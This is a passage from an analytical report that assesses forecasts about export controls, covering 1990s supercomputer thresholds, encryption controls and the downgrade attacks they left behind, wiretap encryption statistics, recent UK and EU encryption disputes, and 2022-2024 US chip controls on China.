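The framework covers both whether people can get a computer and whether the computer matters to the control's goal, which most futility forecasts do not. The study's evidence was weaker than its framework. The researchers had about three months, and companies' estimates of how many machines were too many to track ranged from about 200 to several thousand. At a hearing in September 1998, printed as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), Harold Johnson of GAO testified that the study lacked empirical evidence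 that the computers were uncontrollable and had not assessed which countries could put them to military use. The principal author replied that the government did not have the data for such an assessment.

President Clinton relaxed the controls in October 1995, largely because of the study. The new civilian threshold of 7,000 MTOPS was close to the level that the researchers expected to become uncontrollable a year or two later, so the government acted before anyone could check the forecast. In 1998, the Commerce Department's export bureau, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced that the study had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. That was an easy test, because the study had already described machines twice that fast as uncontrollable in 1995.

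Chinese buyers acquired 77 American computers of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS from January 1996 to September 1997, according to Johnson's testimony. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, part of its report on China's acquisition of American technology, judged that China had been using such machines for nuclear weapons work and that the newly acquired American workstations greatly increased the country's computing power. If China could easily have obtained equivalent machines before 1996, the American workstations would have added much less. But some of the buyers might have obtained licences under the old rules, so the figures do not show how many sales the old threshold had prevented.

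A follow-up study by Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Supercomputers had many military uses, but it had become difficult to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue, and that would suffer severely without a computer governments could still control.

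### Foreign availability as a legal test

Computer companies also argued that foreign competitors would make the sales if American companies could not. The Export Administration Act of 1979 made foreign availability the legal test for such claims. An assessment had to show that foreign suppliers offered products of comparable quality in sufficient quantity and could sell them to the controlled countries without restriction.

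*National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (GAO, 1998) applied this test to computers above 2,000 MTOPS. Three Japanese companies competed with American manufacturers worldwide. Two of them reported no sales to third-tier countries, and the other did not break down its sales by country. A German company had made a few sales to third-tier countries, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan and Germany had export controls similar to those of the United States, so their companies could not sell without restriction. American manufacturers reported losing no sales in third-tier countries to foreign competitors.

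The target countries' own machines were also limited. Officials believed that China's Galaxy and Dawning computers had started at about 2,500 MTOPS and that India's Param could reach about 2,000. China announced 13,000 for its latest Galaxy, but American officials had not confirmed that figure. GAO concluded that third-tier countries did not have unrestricted access to computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources.

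This finding is compatible with the Commerce Department's claim that such computers were widely available, because most of them were American. The department called foreign availability a "Cold War concept" and preferred to consider worldwide availability, although its annual report that year had said that effective controls must be set above the level of foreign availability. The department was right that the foreign availability test has limits, since it doesn't cover second-hand American machines or clusters of American personal computers, and a buyer can use either to get round a control. But the test is well suited to checking the claim that foreign companies will take the sales.

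No law required the government to make this assessment before relaxing a control. From 1998, however, the president had to send Congress a report justifying any increase in the computer threshold. The report had to address the availability from other countries of the computers being released from control, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security.

### The finding of December 2000

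President Clinton raised the threshold to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, but engineers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. A Commerce Department advisory committee had reported this in May 1999, and Livermore had confirmed it in February 2000. Officials instead based the new threshold on the industry's expectation that eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available in early 2001. In December 2000, GAO concluded that the control was ineffective because it applied to individual machines and could not stop countries of concern from linking uncontrolled ones.

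GAO had evidence that the workaround was both possible and in use. A computer centre in India, which the Commerce Department had already listed as an unacceptable risk for diverting goods to weapons of mass destruction or missiles, advertised a new system made of linked workstations. This is much better evidence than a survey of products on sale because it concerns one of the buyers the control targeted.

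The comparison between 70,000 and 28,000 MTOPS is rough. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure of performance, partly because it ignored how quickly data moved inside a computer. Multiplying one computer's rating by the number of computers in a cluster also ignores the time they spend distributing tasks and exchanging results. A 70,000-MTOPS cluster might therefore be far better than a controlled machine at ray tracing but worse at weather forecasting.

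The government also had not worked out what it was giving up by raising the threshold. The president's August report covered 22 military uses, while the 1998 Stanford study had identified 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of those, 47 ran on computers rated between the old civilian threshold of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one.

### The Itanium forecast

In August 2001, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an alliance of American computer companies and trade associations, asked the Commerce Department to raise the threshold. Industry representatives told Defense Department officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. They said China was the most important long-term market and that foreign competitors would capture it if the threshold stayed at 85,000 MTOPS.

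A server of this kind came close to 190,000 MTOPS. On 28 December 2001, President Bush forecast in a report to Congress that such servers would be widely available by early 2002, and he named ten companies as producers. In January, he announced that the threshold would rise to 190,000 MTOPS.

The report did not define "widely available", but it gave a date and listed ten companies, so the forecast could be checked. GAO contacted all ten and published the result in *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002). As of May 2002, only Unisys was making a 32-processor Itanium server. Other companies planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to make one, because there was little software or demand for such powerful servers. A market research firm recorded no shipments in the first quarter of 2002.

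The forecast was even weaker as evidence of foreign competition. Five of the ten companies were foreign (Bull, Fujitsu-Siemens, Hitachi, Mitsubishi and NEC), and none of them was making the server. The only company making it was Unisys, an American firm whose director of government affairs co-chaired the coalition that had asked for the change. Unisys may sincerely have expected its rivals to follow, but officials had an obvious reason to check the forecast.

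The Commerce Department did not carry out a foreign availability assessment. Commerce officials told GAO that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for such studies. The department said it had met with companies and other agencies, analysed the world market and looked at the manufacturers' websites. It did not give GAO the market analysis, and the documents it did provide contained little about the servers beyond the coalition's letter. GAO learned about the companies' plans by asking the companies directly.

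The Commerce Department accepted a claim of foreign availability that was supported by a forecast. Yet GAO had found in an earlier review that the department did not accept such a claim from makers of semiconductor equipment, even though they gave it proof that foreign competitors were selling to controlled destinations.

The mistake may have had little immediate effect. In 2001, the department received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above the old threshold of 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for sales to China. Licences usually restricted where the buyer could keep the computer and how it could be used, but American officials were struggling to enforce these conditions in China, where more than 700 checks were overdue.

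The same figures undermine the industry's warning about lost sales. Sixteen applications in a year suggest a small market, and according to the Defense Department, Japan sold no computers of this class to China, Russia or India in 2001. Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a control level of 28,000 MTOPS, so American companies already faced looser rules than their competitors. Commerce replied that most members wanted to remove computers from the control list.

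### Did clusters make the error irrelevant?

The State Department accepted that the president's report had shortcomings but thought its main conclusion was right. In its comments to GAO, it wrote that governments could no longer control high performance computers effectively because clusters could do the same work in the vast majority of applications, though it conceded that a few algorithms ran poorly on clusters. Los Alamos and Livermore were moving from central mainframes to networks of computers, and some of the countries subject to the controls might be among the best at writing the software. The department said weapons designers could do most of their calculations on uncontrolled computers, though it might take "slightly longer".

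A Defense Department analysis of October 2001, by contrast, had found that clusters did not match the overall performance of the integrated machines that American companies sold, and that foreign use of clusters did not justify releasing every class of high-performance computer from controls. Within the department, officials responsible for science and for technology security policy believed the controls were ineffective because countries of concern could build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS, but the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought those countries still faced significant obstacles.

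A cluster can be good enough for most weapons calculations and still be slower and harder to run than a manufacturer's machine. The State Department's argument is therefore strongest against a policy of denial, while the Defense analysis best supports a policy of imposing delay and cost. An Energy Department review of April 2001 contained evidence for both. It found that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would already be significantly useful to China's nuclear weapons designers, so a threshold of 85,000 was far too high to deny them useful machines. But it also found that faster computers shortened development and made some new studies possible. The State Department gave no figure for "slightly longer", the quantity in dispute.

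Commerce defended the higher threshold by quoting GAO's finding from 2000 that clusters had made the control ineffective. GAO replied that buyers who used clusters still lost speed and had to do extra work, and that the new threshold would spare them this burden. This was a good answer, but it also means that "ineffective" had been too strong a word in 2000, because the control still imposed a burden worth keeping even though it could no longer deny buyers the computing power.

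In 1994, a classified government study warned that advances in computing would seriously impair the controls by the turn of the century, and the clusters of 1999 confirmed this general forecast. The Itanium forecast concerned a different workaround, buying a single powerful machine from another supplier, and depended on several companies bringing a particular product to market within a few months. Progress in processors and networks made it likely that such machines would eventually become common, but was not enough to establish that Hitachi or Dell would be selling one by the spring of 2002. When a control is meant to cause delay, an error of a year or more in the forecast date can determine whether relaxing it is premature.

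The general forecast was also no reason to choose 190,000. If clusters had made control impossible, the government could have abolished the threshold or set it at the level clusters had reached, an option the Livermore analysts had discussed. Instead, it took the figure from the Itanium server's rating. The State Department offered clustering as the main justification only after GAO found that nine of the ten companies were not making the server. The president's report had said only that officials would assess the effect of clustering in a later review.

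## What happened after the encryption controls were relaxed, 2000 to 2026

Most of the encryption controls ended in January 2000, which makes it easier to compare the years before and after than it is for the supercomputer controls, which weakened gradually as ordinary machines caught up with the threshold. If the encryption controls had been the main obstacle to strong encryption, its use should have risen quickly once American companies could export it freely.

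### Encryption on the web

Websites encrypt their pages with HTTPS, a protocol from the mid-1990s. Its encryption layer was originally called SSL and is now called TLS. To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the right site.

Seventeen years after the controls were relaxed, in early 2017, Firefox users loaded half of their pages over HTTPS, according to Threatpost's *HTTPS Hits 50 Percent Traffic Milestone* (2017). Google's figures, cited in Cloudwards' *Google Chrome Will Make HTTPS Default in October 2026*, show the share rising from 30% to 45% in 2015 to 95% to 99% in 2020, with little change since. TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* reports that HTTPS protected 98.86% of requests from people that quarter on the network of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites.

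Aertsen (2016), in *How to bring HTTPS to the masses*, blamed technical complexity and poor economic incentives for site owners' delay in adopting encryption that was already available. Helme wrote in *The encrypted web is coming* that many hosting companies had sold HTTPS as a "premium" extra. Google's *Transparency Report* adds that some organisations lacked the technical resources or did not consider encryption a priority.

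These obstacles shrank when the non-profit Let's Encrypt began giving away certificates in late 2015 and browsers began warning users about unencrypted pages. Government pressure also helped. *Tracking the US government's progress on moving to HTTPS* (2017), by the federal technology office 18F, found that a White House policy had raised the share of executive-branch sites using HTTPS from a clear minority to a clear majority.

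The long wait suggests that cost and indifference were enough to keep encryption rare without export controls. Officials who attributed low use abroad in the 1990s to the controls probably overstated their effect. But online shops encrypted their payment pages long before 2017, so the share of all pages using HTTPS understates how well it protected the most valuable data. The controls may also have left behind habits and software that slowed adoption after 2000.

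The same history counts against Henry Wolfe's confidence that foreign users would look for stronger encryption. For years, most site owners did not encrypt their sites, even when encryption was legal and the software was free. When encryption did spread, browser makers and the owners of large sites had switched it on for users, few of whom had looked for it. Thompson, Savage and colleagues found in 2018 that most page visits were encrypted only because a minority of popular sites supported HTTPS. This fits the National Research Council committee's argument that most people use whatever encryption comes with their programs.

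### Encryption in American wiretaps

Police wiretaps offer a second measure. Since 2000, US law has required officials to report how often they meet encryption during court-ordered wiretaps and whether it stops them from reading the messages. The counts below combine state and federal cases.

| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Police could not decipher |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 16 | 0 |
| 2006 | 0 | 0 |
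| 2010 | 6 | 0 |
| 2013 | 41 | 9 |
| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

The latest figures come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*, and those for 2001 and 2024 come from the office's earlier reports. Figures for the years between come from Bellovin's *wiretaps and encryption* (2007), Schneier's *Cryptography and Wiretapping*, International Business Times' *Phone Wiretaps Increase As Cost Of Warrants Drops by 25%*, and Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016).

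Americans had always been free to use encryption of any strength within the United States, but for more than a decade after 2000, wiretap targets almost never used encryption that stopped police from understanding what they said. The computer scientist Matt Blaze concluded from wiretap figures up to 2010 that freely available cryptography had done little to hinder investigations, "despite dire predictions to the contrary".

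That conclusion no longer holds. In 2015, police encountered encryption in 13 of 4,148 authorised wiretaps, or 0.3%. In 2025, they encountered it in 525 of 1,735, about 30%, and in more than nine out of ten of those cases they could not decipher the messages. The true figure may be above 30%, because prosecutors had sent no data for 329 of the authorised wiretaps. The reports do not name the programs involved, but the increase followed the arrival of messaging apps that encrypt everything by default. In 2016, for example, WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption for all its users, so that only the sender and recipient could read a message.

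The early counts may also have missed the cases in which encryption mattered most. The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015) quotes Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, who said that agents tended not to pursue a wiretap when they expected the suspect to use an encrypted device. The number of authorised wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025, which is consistent with agents giving up on them, but there were other causes. In 2025, for instance, the Drug Enforcement Administration's wiretaps returned to their normal level after it cleared a backlog of cases.

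Police who warned in the 1990s that encryption would defeat wiretaps were therefore right, but it happened about 20 years later than they expected. The figures do not show how successfully the NSA monitored the foreign communications that had prompted the export controls.

### Leftovers of the export rules

In 2015 and 2016, researchers discovered that the 1990s controls were still weakening the web. When a browser connects to a secure site, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server chooses one. The designers of SSL had included deliberately weak methods, known as *export-grade*, to comply with the export rules. Many servers still accepted them 15 years after the rules changed, because administrators had learned to support every method in case an old browser needed it.

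In a *downgrade attack*, someone who controls part of the network between a browser and a server alters the first messages they exchange. The browser and server then agree to use weak encryption even though both support strong encryption, and the attacker breaks the weak encryption.

The FREAK attack, which researchers announced on 3 March 2015, used export-grade keys for RSA, a method whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into primes. The export version used a number of only 512 bits, which by 2015 anyone could factor on rented computers for about $100, according to Adrian's *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*. The attacker made the server send this short key, and a bug in many browsers, including versions of Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome, made them accept it without having asked for it.

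Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports that 36.7% of HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates were vulnerable on the day of the announcement and 6.5% a week later. Administrators could hardly have removed the weak method so quickly if many of their visitors had depended on it, so most servers probably still supported it only because nobody had turned it off. Among the million most popular domains, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%.

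Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described Logjam, a similar downgrade attack on Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on keys. This time the flaw was in the protocol itself, so it affected every modern browser. Diffie-Hellman depends on a large prime number, and the export version used a 512-bit prime. After about a week of computing for a given prime, an attacker could break individual connections that used it in less than a minute. Many servers shared the same prime, so one week of computing covered about 80% of those that accepted the export version. Logjam affected 8.4% of the top million domains.

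The DROWN attack, disclosed on 1 March 2016, exploited SSLv2, a 1995 version of the protocol that was replaced within a year. In SSLv2's export mode, the browser sent all but five bytes of the key unencrypted, leaving 40 secret bits, the limit in the 1992 agreement. An attacker could use a server that still supported SSLv2 to break modern connections protected by the same RSA key. Only 17% of HTTPS servers supported SSLv2, but Adrian reports that 33% were exposed, because operators had reused keys on several machines. More than three weeks later, 28% were still exposed.

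The export controls changed how secure web servers worked, and a third of those servers were still affected 15 years after the controls were relaxed. Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before designers drafted the next version of SSL in the mid-1990s. Programming errors and careless administration also contributed, but without the export rules there would have been no export-grade encryption methods to leave switched on.

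None of this shows that the controls helped American intelligence as intended. The researchers counted servers that could have been attacked and did not measure how many messages were intercepted. The weakness also put American users at risk, because any government or criminal in the right place on the network could exploit it. Adrian and colleagues did find that leaked NSA documents were consistent with the agency having broken a widely shared 1024-bit prime, but that prime was of ordinary strength for its time, not export-grade.

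Adrian also draws a lesson for newer proposals to give police access to encrypted data, arguing that weakened encryption is "arguably less intrusive than backdoors, but still devastating". A *back door* is a deliberate way around encryption. The comparison gives good reason to expect that a back door would remain after it had served its purpose and affect people it was never meant for.

### The 2016 survey

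By 2016, some members of Congress wanted to require American companies to build law enforcement access into their products. In response, *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated the 1999 count of foreign encryption products.

Schneier and colleagues found 865 encryption products from 55 countries. Of these, 546 came from outside the United States, including 112 from Germany, the most of any foreign country. About 44% of the foreign products were free, and 34% were open source, so anyone could inspect and copy the code. There were fewer foreign products than the 805 counted in 1999, and very few of those earlier products were still on the list. Because of this turnover, a product's presence in a survey is weak evidence that anyone can rely on it for years.

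They claim in their introduction that the 1999 researchers had shown that the export controls "did nothing to reduce" the availability of encryption around the world. A count alone cannot show this, because it doesn't tell us how much encryption would have been available without the controls.

Schneier also forecast, in a press release quoted by The Intercept, that if the United States required back doors, "criminals and terrorists will switch to more secure foreign alternatives", and the people most affected would be innocent users who did not know enough to avoid the weakened products. Two years later, technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, forecast the opposite, arguing that criminals would not simply switch services once they knew that police had access (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

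### The phones that police could read

Criminals' use of specialist encrypted phones has since provided a partial test of the forecasts of workarounds. EncroChat sold modified Android handsets and charged about €1,500 for a six-month subscription. It had around 60,000 users by 2020, when French and Dutch police placed malware on the handsets and read the messages for months before the company noticed. In 2023, Europol, the EU's police agency, said the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests.

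The FBI ran another encrypted phone service, ANOM, itself. After American authorities shut down the encrypted phone company Phantom Secure in 2018, an informant supplied the FBI with a replacement, which trusted middlemen sold to criminals. The phones secretly sent investigators a copy of every message. Demand grew after police broke into EncroChat and a rival, Sky ECC, and some of their users switched to ANOM. By June 2021, when the FBI and its partners revealed the operation, they had distributed about 12,000 devices and collected 27 million messages, and police had made more than 800 arrests.

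Schneier was right that serious criminals will pay for special products and change suppliers when they have to, but the alternatives were not "more secure" for them. A drug trafficker cannot easily judge whether a phone's encryption works or who runs the company. A network used mostly by criminals is also an attractive target, since police can break into it without reading many innocent people's messages. Schneier and colleagues had counted products whose makers claimed they were secure, and The Intercept noted at the time that it was unclear which were unbreakable.

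The evidence is also skewed, because police announce the networks they have broken and nobody can list the ones they haven't. Criminals who used a well-designed free app such as Signal, rather than a phone sold to them by other criminals, would not appear in those announcements. Their communications might instead be among the 486 American wiretaps that police could not decipher in 2025. EncroChat's customers were also not trying to avoid a back door required by law, so their choice is not evidence of how many ordinary offenders would leave a popular app if a government imposed one.

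The phone cases only partly support the argument for mandatory access. They show that police can still reach criminals who move to specialist products, but police read their messages by hacking one network and running another, without requiring popular services to weaken their encryption.

### British and European demands, 2025 to 2026

The British government has come closest to testing the two forecasts. Apple's Advanced Data Protection stores the keys to most of a user's iCloud data, including backups and photos, only on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot hand the data over. Early in 2025, newspapers reported that the government had secretly given Apple a *technical capability notice*, an order to maintain the ability to provide such data. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain that February.

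In August 2025, the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times then reported a second order, issued in September. Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal judges hearing the case, record these events and Apple's new legal challenge in July 2026. On 19 November 2026, they confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Keenan and Basri (2026) write in *The Ticker Tape* that this was the first time a British court had confirmed such an order against the government's wishes. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and the parties expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027.

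The second notice reportedly applies only to Britain, and Apple still offers the feature elsewhere (anoni.net community, *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026). New British users cannot turn the feature on, and in November 2026 Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off. The notice has thus removed strong encryption from a popular product for most people in one country, much as the export controls did for foreign buyers in the 1990s. A determined criminal in Britain can store backups with another program. Schneier and the GCHQ officials disagreed about whether many criminals do this, and no public figures settle the question. Press coverage has given criminals time to react, and the tribunal found that confirming the notice would add little to what adversaries already knew from it.

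In the European Union, the dispute is mainly about a proposed law against child sexual abuse, which critics call "Chat Control". The European Commission's original 2022 version would have let authorities order the scanning of encrypted messages. By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Temporary rules, valid until April 2028, let companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily.

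The exclusion soon looked less secure. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal to remove the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The proposal came from Ireland, which chairs the negotiations for the member states. The German Bar Association warned that the change could permit *client-side scanning*, in which software checks messages on the user's device before they are encrypted. *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026) reports that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators are due to finish on 8 December, but Reuter thought it far from certain that they would.

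Offenders could avoid voluntary scanning by moving to an app that does not scan. A policy meant to find every offender would then fail, but one meant to catch those who stay on the large services could still work. The German Bar Association argues that searches of private messages should require concrete suspicion and a judge's order, even when a company searches voluntarily. That objection applies regardless of how many offenders would move.

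## Chip export controls, 2022 to 2024: redesigned chips and Chinese manufacturing

In October 2022, twenty years after raising the supercomputer threshold to 190,000 MTOPS, the United States again began controlling computing hardware by its performance. The new rules restricted China's access to chips used to train AI models and to the machines that make them. Before the government published these rules, one critic had forecast that chip bans would fail. Within a year of their publication, Nvidia was selling chips redesigned to avoid the new threshold, and a Chinese factory was making phone chips more advanced than American officials had meant to allow.

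### What the October 2022 rules covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) stated the aim as limiting China's ability to obtain advanced chips and to develop AI and supercomputers for military uses and surveillance. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip reached both of these levels:

- **Processing:** the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, came to 4,800 or more.
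- **Bandwidth:** the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, just over the threshold. The bandwidth threshold mattered because developers train large models on many chips that must keep exchanging results. The bureau said it would refuse most licence applications.

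The rules also covered some obvious ways around the chip threshold. A foreign factory that used certain American technology needed a licence to make such chips for China. Sellers needed a licence for many kinds of parts if they knew the parts were for a Chinese supercomputer. The bureau defined a supercomputer by the combined performance of the whole system, so sellers could not avoid the rule by supplying weaker chips alone for clustering.

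To stop China from making its own substitutes, the US government restricted supplies to advanced Chinese chip factories. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), these included factories making logic chips, which process data, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. The nanometre figures are names for generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean more advanced generations. Americans also needed a licence to help these factories.

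Supporters thought the rules were enforceable because so few companies could supply what China needed. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes several of these bottlenecks. Nvidia had an estimated 95% of AI chip sales in China in 2022. All the companies with mature software for designing 7-nanometre chips were American. Only ASML, a Dutch company, made complete machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch government was already keeping those machines from China. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese manufacturers together could produce less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment that a 7-nanometre factory needs.

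### Early forecasts of failure

Restrictions on AI chip sales had first become public at the start of September 2022, and CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* notes that they drew weeks of criticism. Rakesh Kumar, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, published his forecast in Fortune on 28 September, nine days before the full rules came out. The headline declared that chip bans "won't even work". Kumar (2022), in *Chip bans on countries like China will hurt the U.S*, was more careful in the article itself, writing that controls "might not actually stop" China from getting advanced chips. He gave four reasons:

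- Chinese firms could use new ways of packaging chips together, or older lithography machines, to match the most advanced chips at a higher cost.
- If one supplier stopped selling a component, China could usually go to another.
- Other countries might not support the controls for long, because China was such a large market.
- China had the engineers and the money to develop the technology itself.

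Kumar thought higher costs would hurt Chinese consumer devices but would not deter military buyers. He also conceded that controls might slow China down. If the controls were meant to delay China, he was forecasting partial success. He gave no date by which China would catch up.

In September 2023, Dally told the Senate that no country controlled a chokepoint. Ansgar Baums developed that argument in *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls*, written for the Stimson Center in February 2024. Baums reported that managers in the chip industry did not believe any company could hold a chokepoint for long, because most manufacturing problems have more than one solution. On this view, restricting a technology mainly encourages customers to replace it. Baums granted that the controls might give the United States a temporary advantage, but thought China would use the time to build an industry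 that no longer needed American products.

Baums also quoted US national security adviser Jake Sullivan's aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. To show that controls cannot achieve this, a forecaster has to compare China's progress with that of the United States, because the US lead can grow even while China improves.

### Nvidia's A800 and H800

The 2022 rule's chip threshold applied only to chips that reached set levels of both processing power and bandwidth, so a chip below either level needed no licence under that threshold. Nvidia kept the processing power of the A100 and its faster successor, the H100, but cut the bandwidth to below the limit. It legally sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800.

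CSIS reported a performance penalty of 10% to 30% for training a large model on these chips. If that means the chips worked at 70% to 90% of the normal speed, a Chinese company would need 11% to 43% more of them to finish in the same time. That was a significant expense, but a large technology company could afford it, especially with government subsidies. Industry sources expected the penalty to grow as developers needed faster connections. Still, Chinese cloud companies' demand for the chips was high, which is strong evidence that the rule's targets were using the workaround.

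The Bureau of Industry and Security changed the rule in October 2023, saying in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good as the controlled ones for training AI models. It dropped the bandwidth test, so a processing score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence. The A800 had the same processing power as the A100, and its lower bandwidth no longer exempted it.

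Buyers could have avoided the limit on processing score by using more, smaller chips, so the bureau added a limit on *performance density*, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. For example, if a designer replaced an 800-square-millimetre chip scoring 4,800 with three chips, each with a third of the area and a third of the score, each would still have a density of 6 and need a licence. A lower tier covered somewhat weaker chips, some of which exporters could ship to China after notifying the bureau.

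The bureau also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad.

Nvidia responded with more chips for the Chinese market, and Baums noted that the press was reporting on them within about a month. The best known was the H20, which had more memory than the usual version of the H100 but less than a third of the processing power. By Nvidia's specifications, the H100 scores about 15,800 on the bureau's measure, while the H20 had to stay below 4,800 to avoid the licence requirement.

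### Huawei's 7-nanometre phone chip

On 29 August 2023, the Chinese company Huawei launched the Mate60 Pro phone. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced maker of logic chips, had made the phone's 7-nanometre main chip without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. American officials had been trying since 2020 to keep SMIC from making chips this advanced.

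A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The older *deep ultraviolet* machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, and cannot print the densest parts of a 7-nanometre chip in one exposure. The manufacturer can instead use *multiple patterning*, which divides a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints them in turn, with each set of lines falling in the gaps left by the last.

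Every extra pass takes machine time and adds steps such as coating and etching, so the factory finishes fewer wafers. The passes also have to line up almost perfectly, and each one can ruin a chip. In a hypothetical example, if a chip has ten critical layers and each pass spoils 1% of the chips, the share of usable chips, called the *yield*, is about 90% with one pass per layer and about 74% with three. The factory pays for the whole wafer whatever the yield, so a low yield makes each usable chip more expensive.

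The method was well known. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had mass-produced 7-nanometre chips without EUV by 2018. SMIC was selling simpler 7-nanometre chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, two months before Kumar's article. He was right about older lithography, but the workaround already existed when he wrote. The important unknowns were how many chips SMIC could make and at what cost.

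The best public figures for 2023 come from CSIS, which relied on unnamed industry sources:

| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| SMIC's capacity for 14- and 7-nanometre chips together | 35,000 wafers a month |
| Share of that capacity making 7-nanometre chips | About one third |
| SMIC's 7-nanometre yield | About 50% |
| TSMC's yield in early 7-nanometre production, 2017 | 76% |
| SMIC's likely combined capacity by the end of 2024 | 50,000 wafers a month |

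CSIS assumed that a wafer holds 550 of Huawei's phone chips. On these figures, SMIC could make about 38 million good chips a year. That would cover the roughly 20 million phones with the new chip that Huawei expected to sell in 2023, but not the 60 million it reportedly hoped to sell in 2024. To meet the 2024 target, SMIC would have to improve its yield or move more of its capacity to 7 nanometres.

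The same production line could make AI chips. CSIS estimated that SMIC might produce 10 million a year even at low yields. But the estimate assumed that SMIC would make 35,000 7-nanometre wafers a month, about three times the current amount, and use none of them for phones. AI chips are also much larger than phone chips, so each defect wastes more silicon. Customers who left Nvidia would also have to give up its CUDA software, which many AI programmers relied on.

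The phone shows that the October 2022 rules failed in one of their aims, which CSIS describes as pushing Chinese manufacturing back to technology older than 14 nanometres. SMIC's best technology improved instead. But the rules came too late to be a good test of whether equipment controls can work. Under an earlier restriction on SMIC, from December 2020, the Commerce Department presumed refusal only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. Hardly any equipment qualified, because factories can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their machines when they move from 14 nanometres to the next generation. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the department approved 188 licences, worth nearly $42 billion, for SMIC's suppliers.

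SMIC could also keep buying chipmaking equipment from other countries after October 2022. Japan's export controls on it began in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September, with some deliveries allowed until the end of the year. China's imports of the equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5.0 billion in the same months of 2023, and most came from those two countries. Kumar was therefore right for about a year that China would find other suppliers, but his doubts about allied support were less accurate, since the two most important allies did impose controls.

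### Partial failure and total failure

Chinese state media presented the Mate60 Pro as proof that American sanctions had failed. CSIS replied that there is "a big difference" between showing that controls have not achieved everything and showing that they are "strategically useless". Either claim might be true, but evidence that the controls fell short does not establish that they are useless.

Huawei's sales support this distinction. In 2020, the United States stopped foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for the company. Huawei had sold 240 million phones in 2019, and early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million that year. Even sales of 60 million in 2024 would be a quarter of the 2019 figure. Part of the fall came from Huawei selling its Honor phone business, but it did so because it was short of chips. The new phone showed that the control was losing its effect after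 three years, but by then it had badly damaged Huawei's phone business.

But the distinction does not show that the 2022 rules achieved anything, and CSIS was doubtful about some of them. It thought that only sudden, China-wide restrictions by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together offered a clear way to shut SMIC's advanced factories. Supporters can always say that a disappointing control came too late or was too weak. This is plausible for SMIC, given the licences, but it needs the same kind of evidence as a forecast of futility, because otherwise no failure could count against controls.

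### What *Whack-a-Chip* documented

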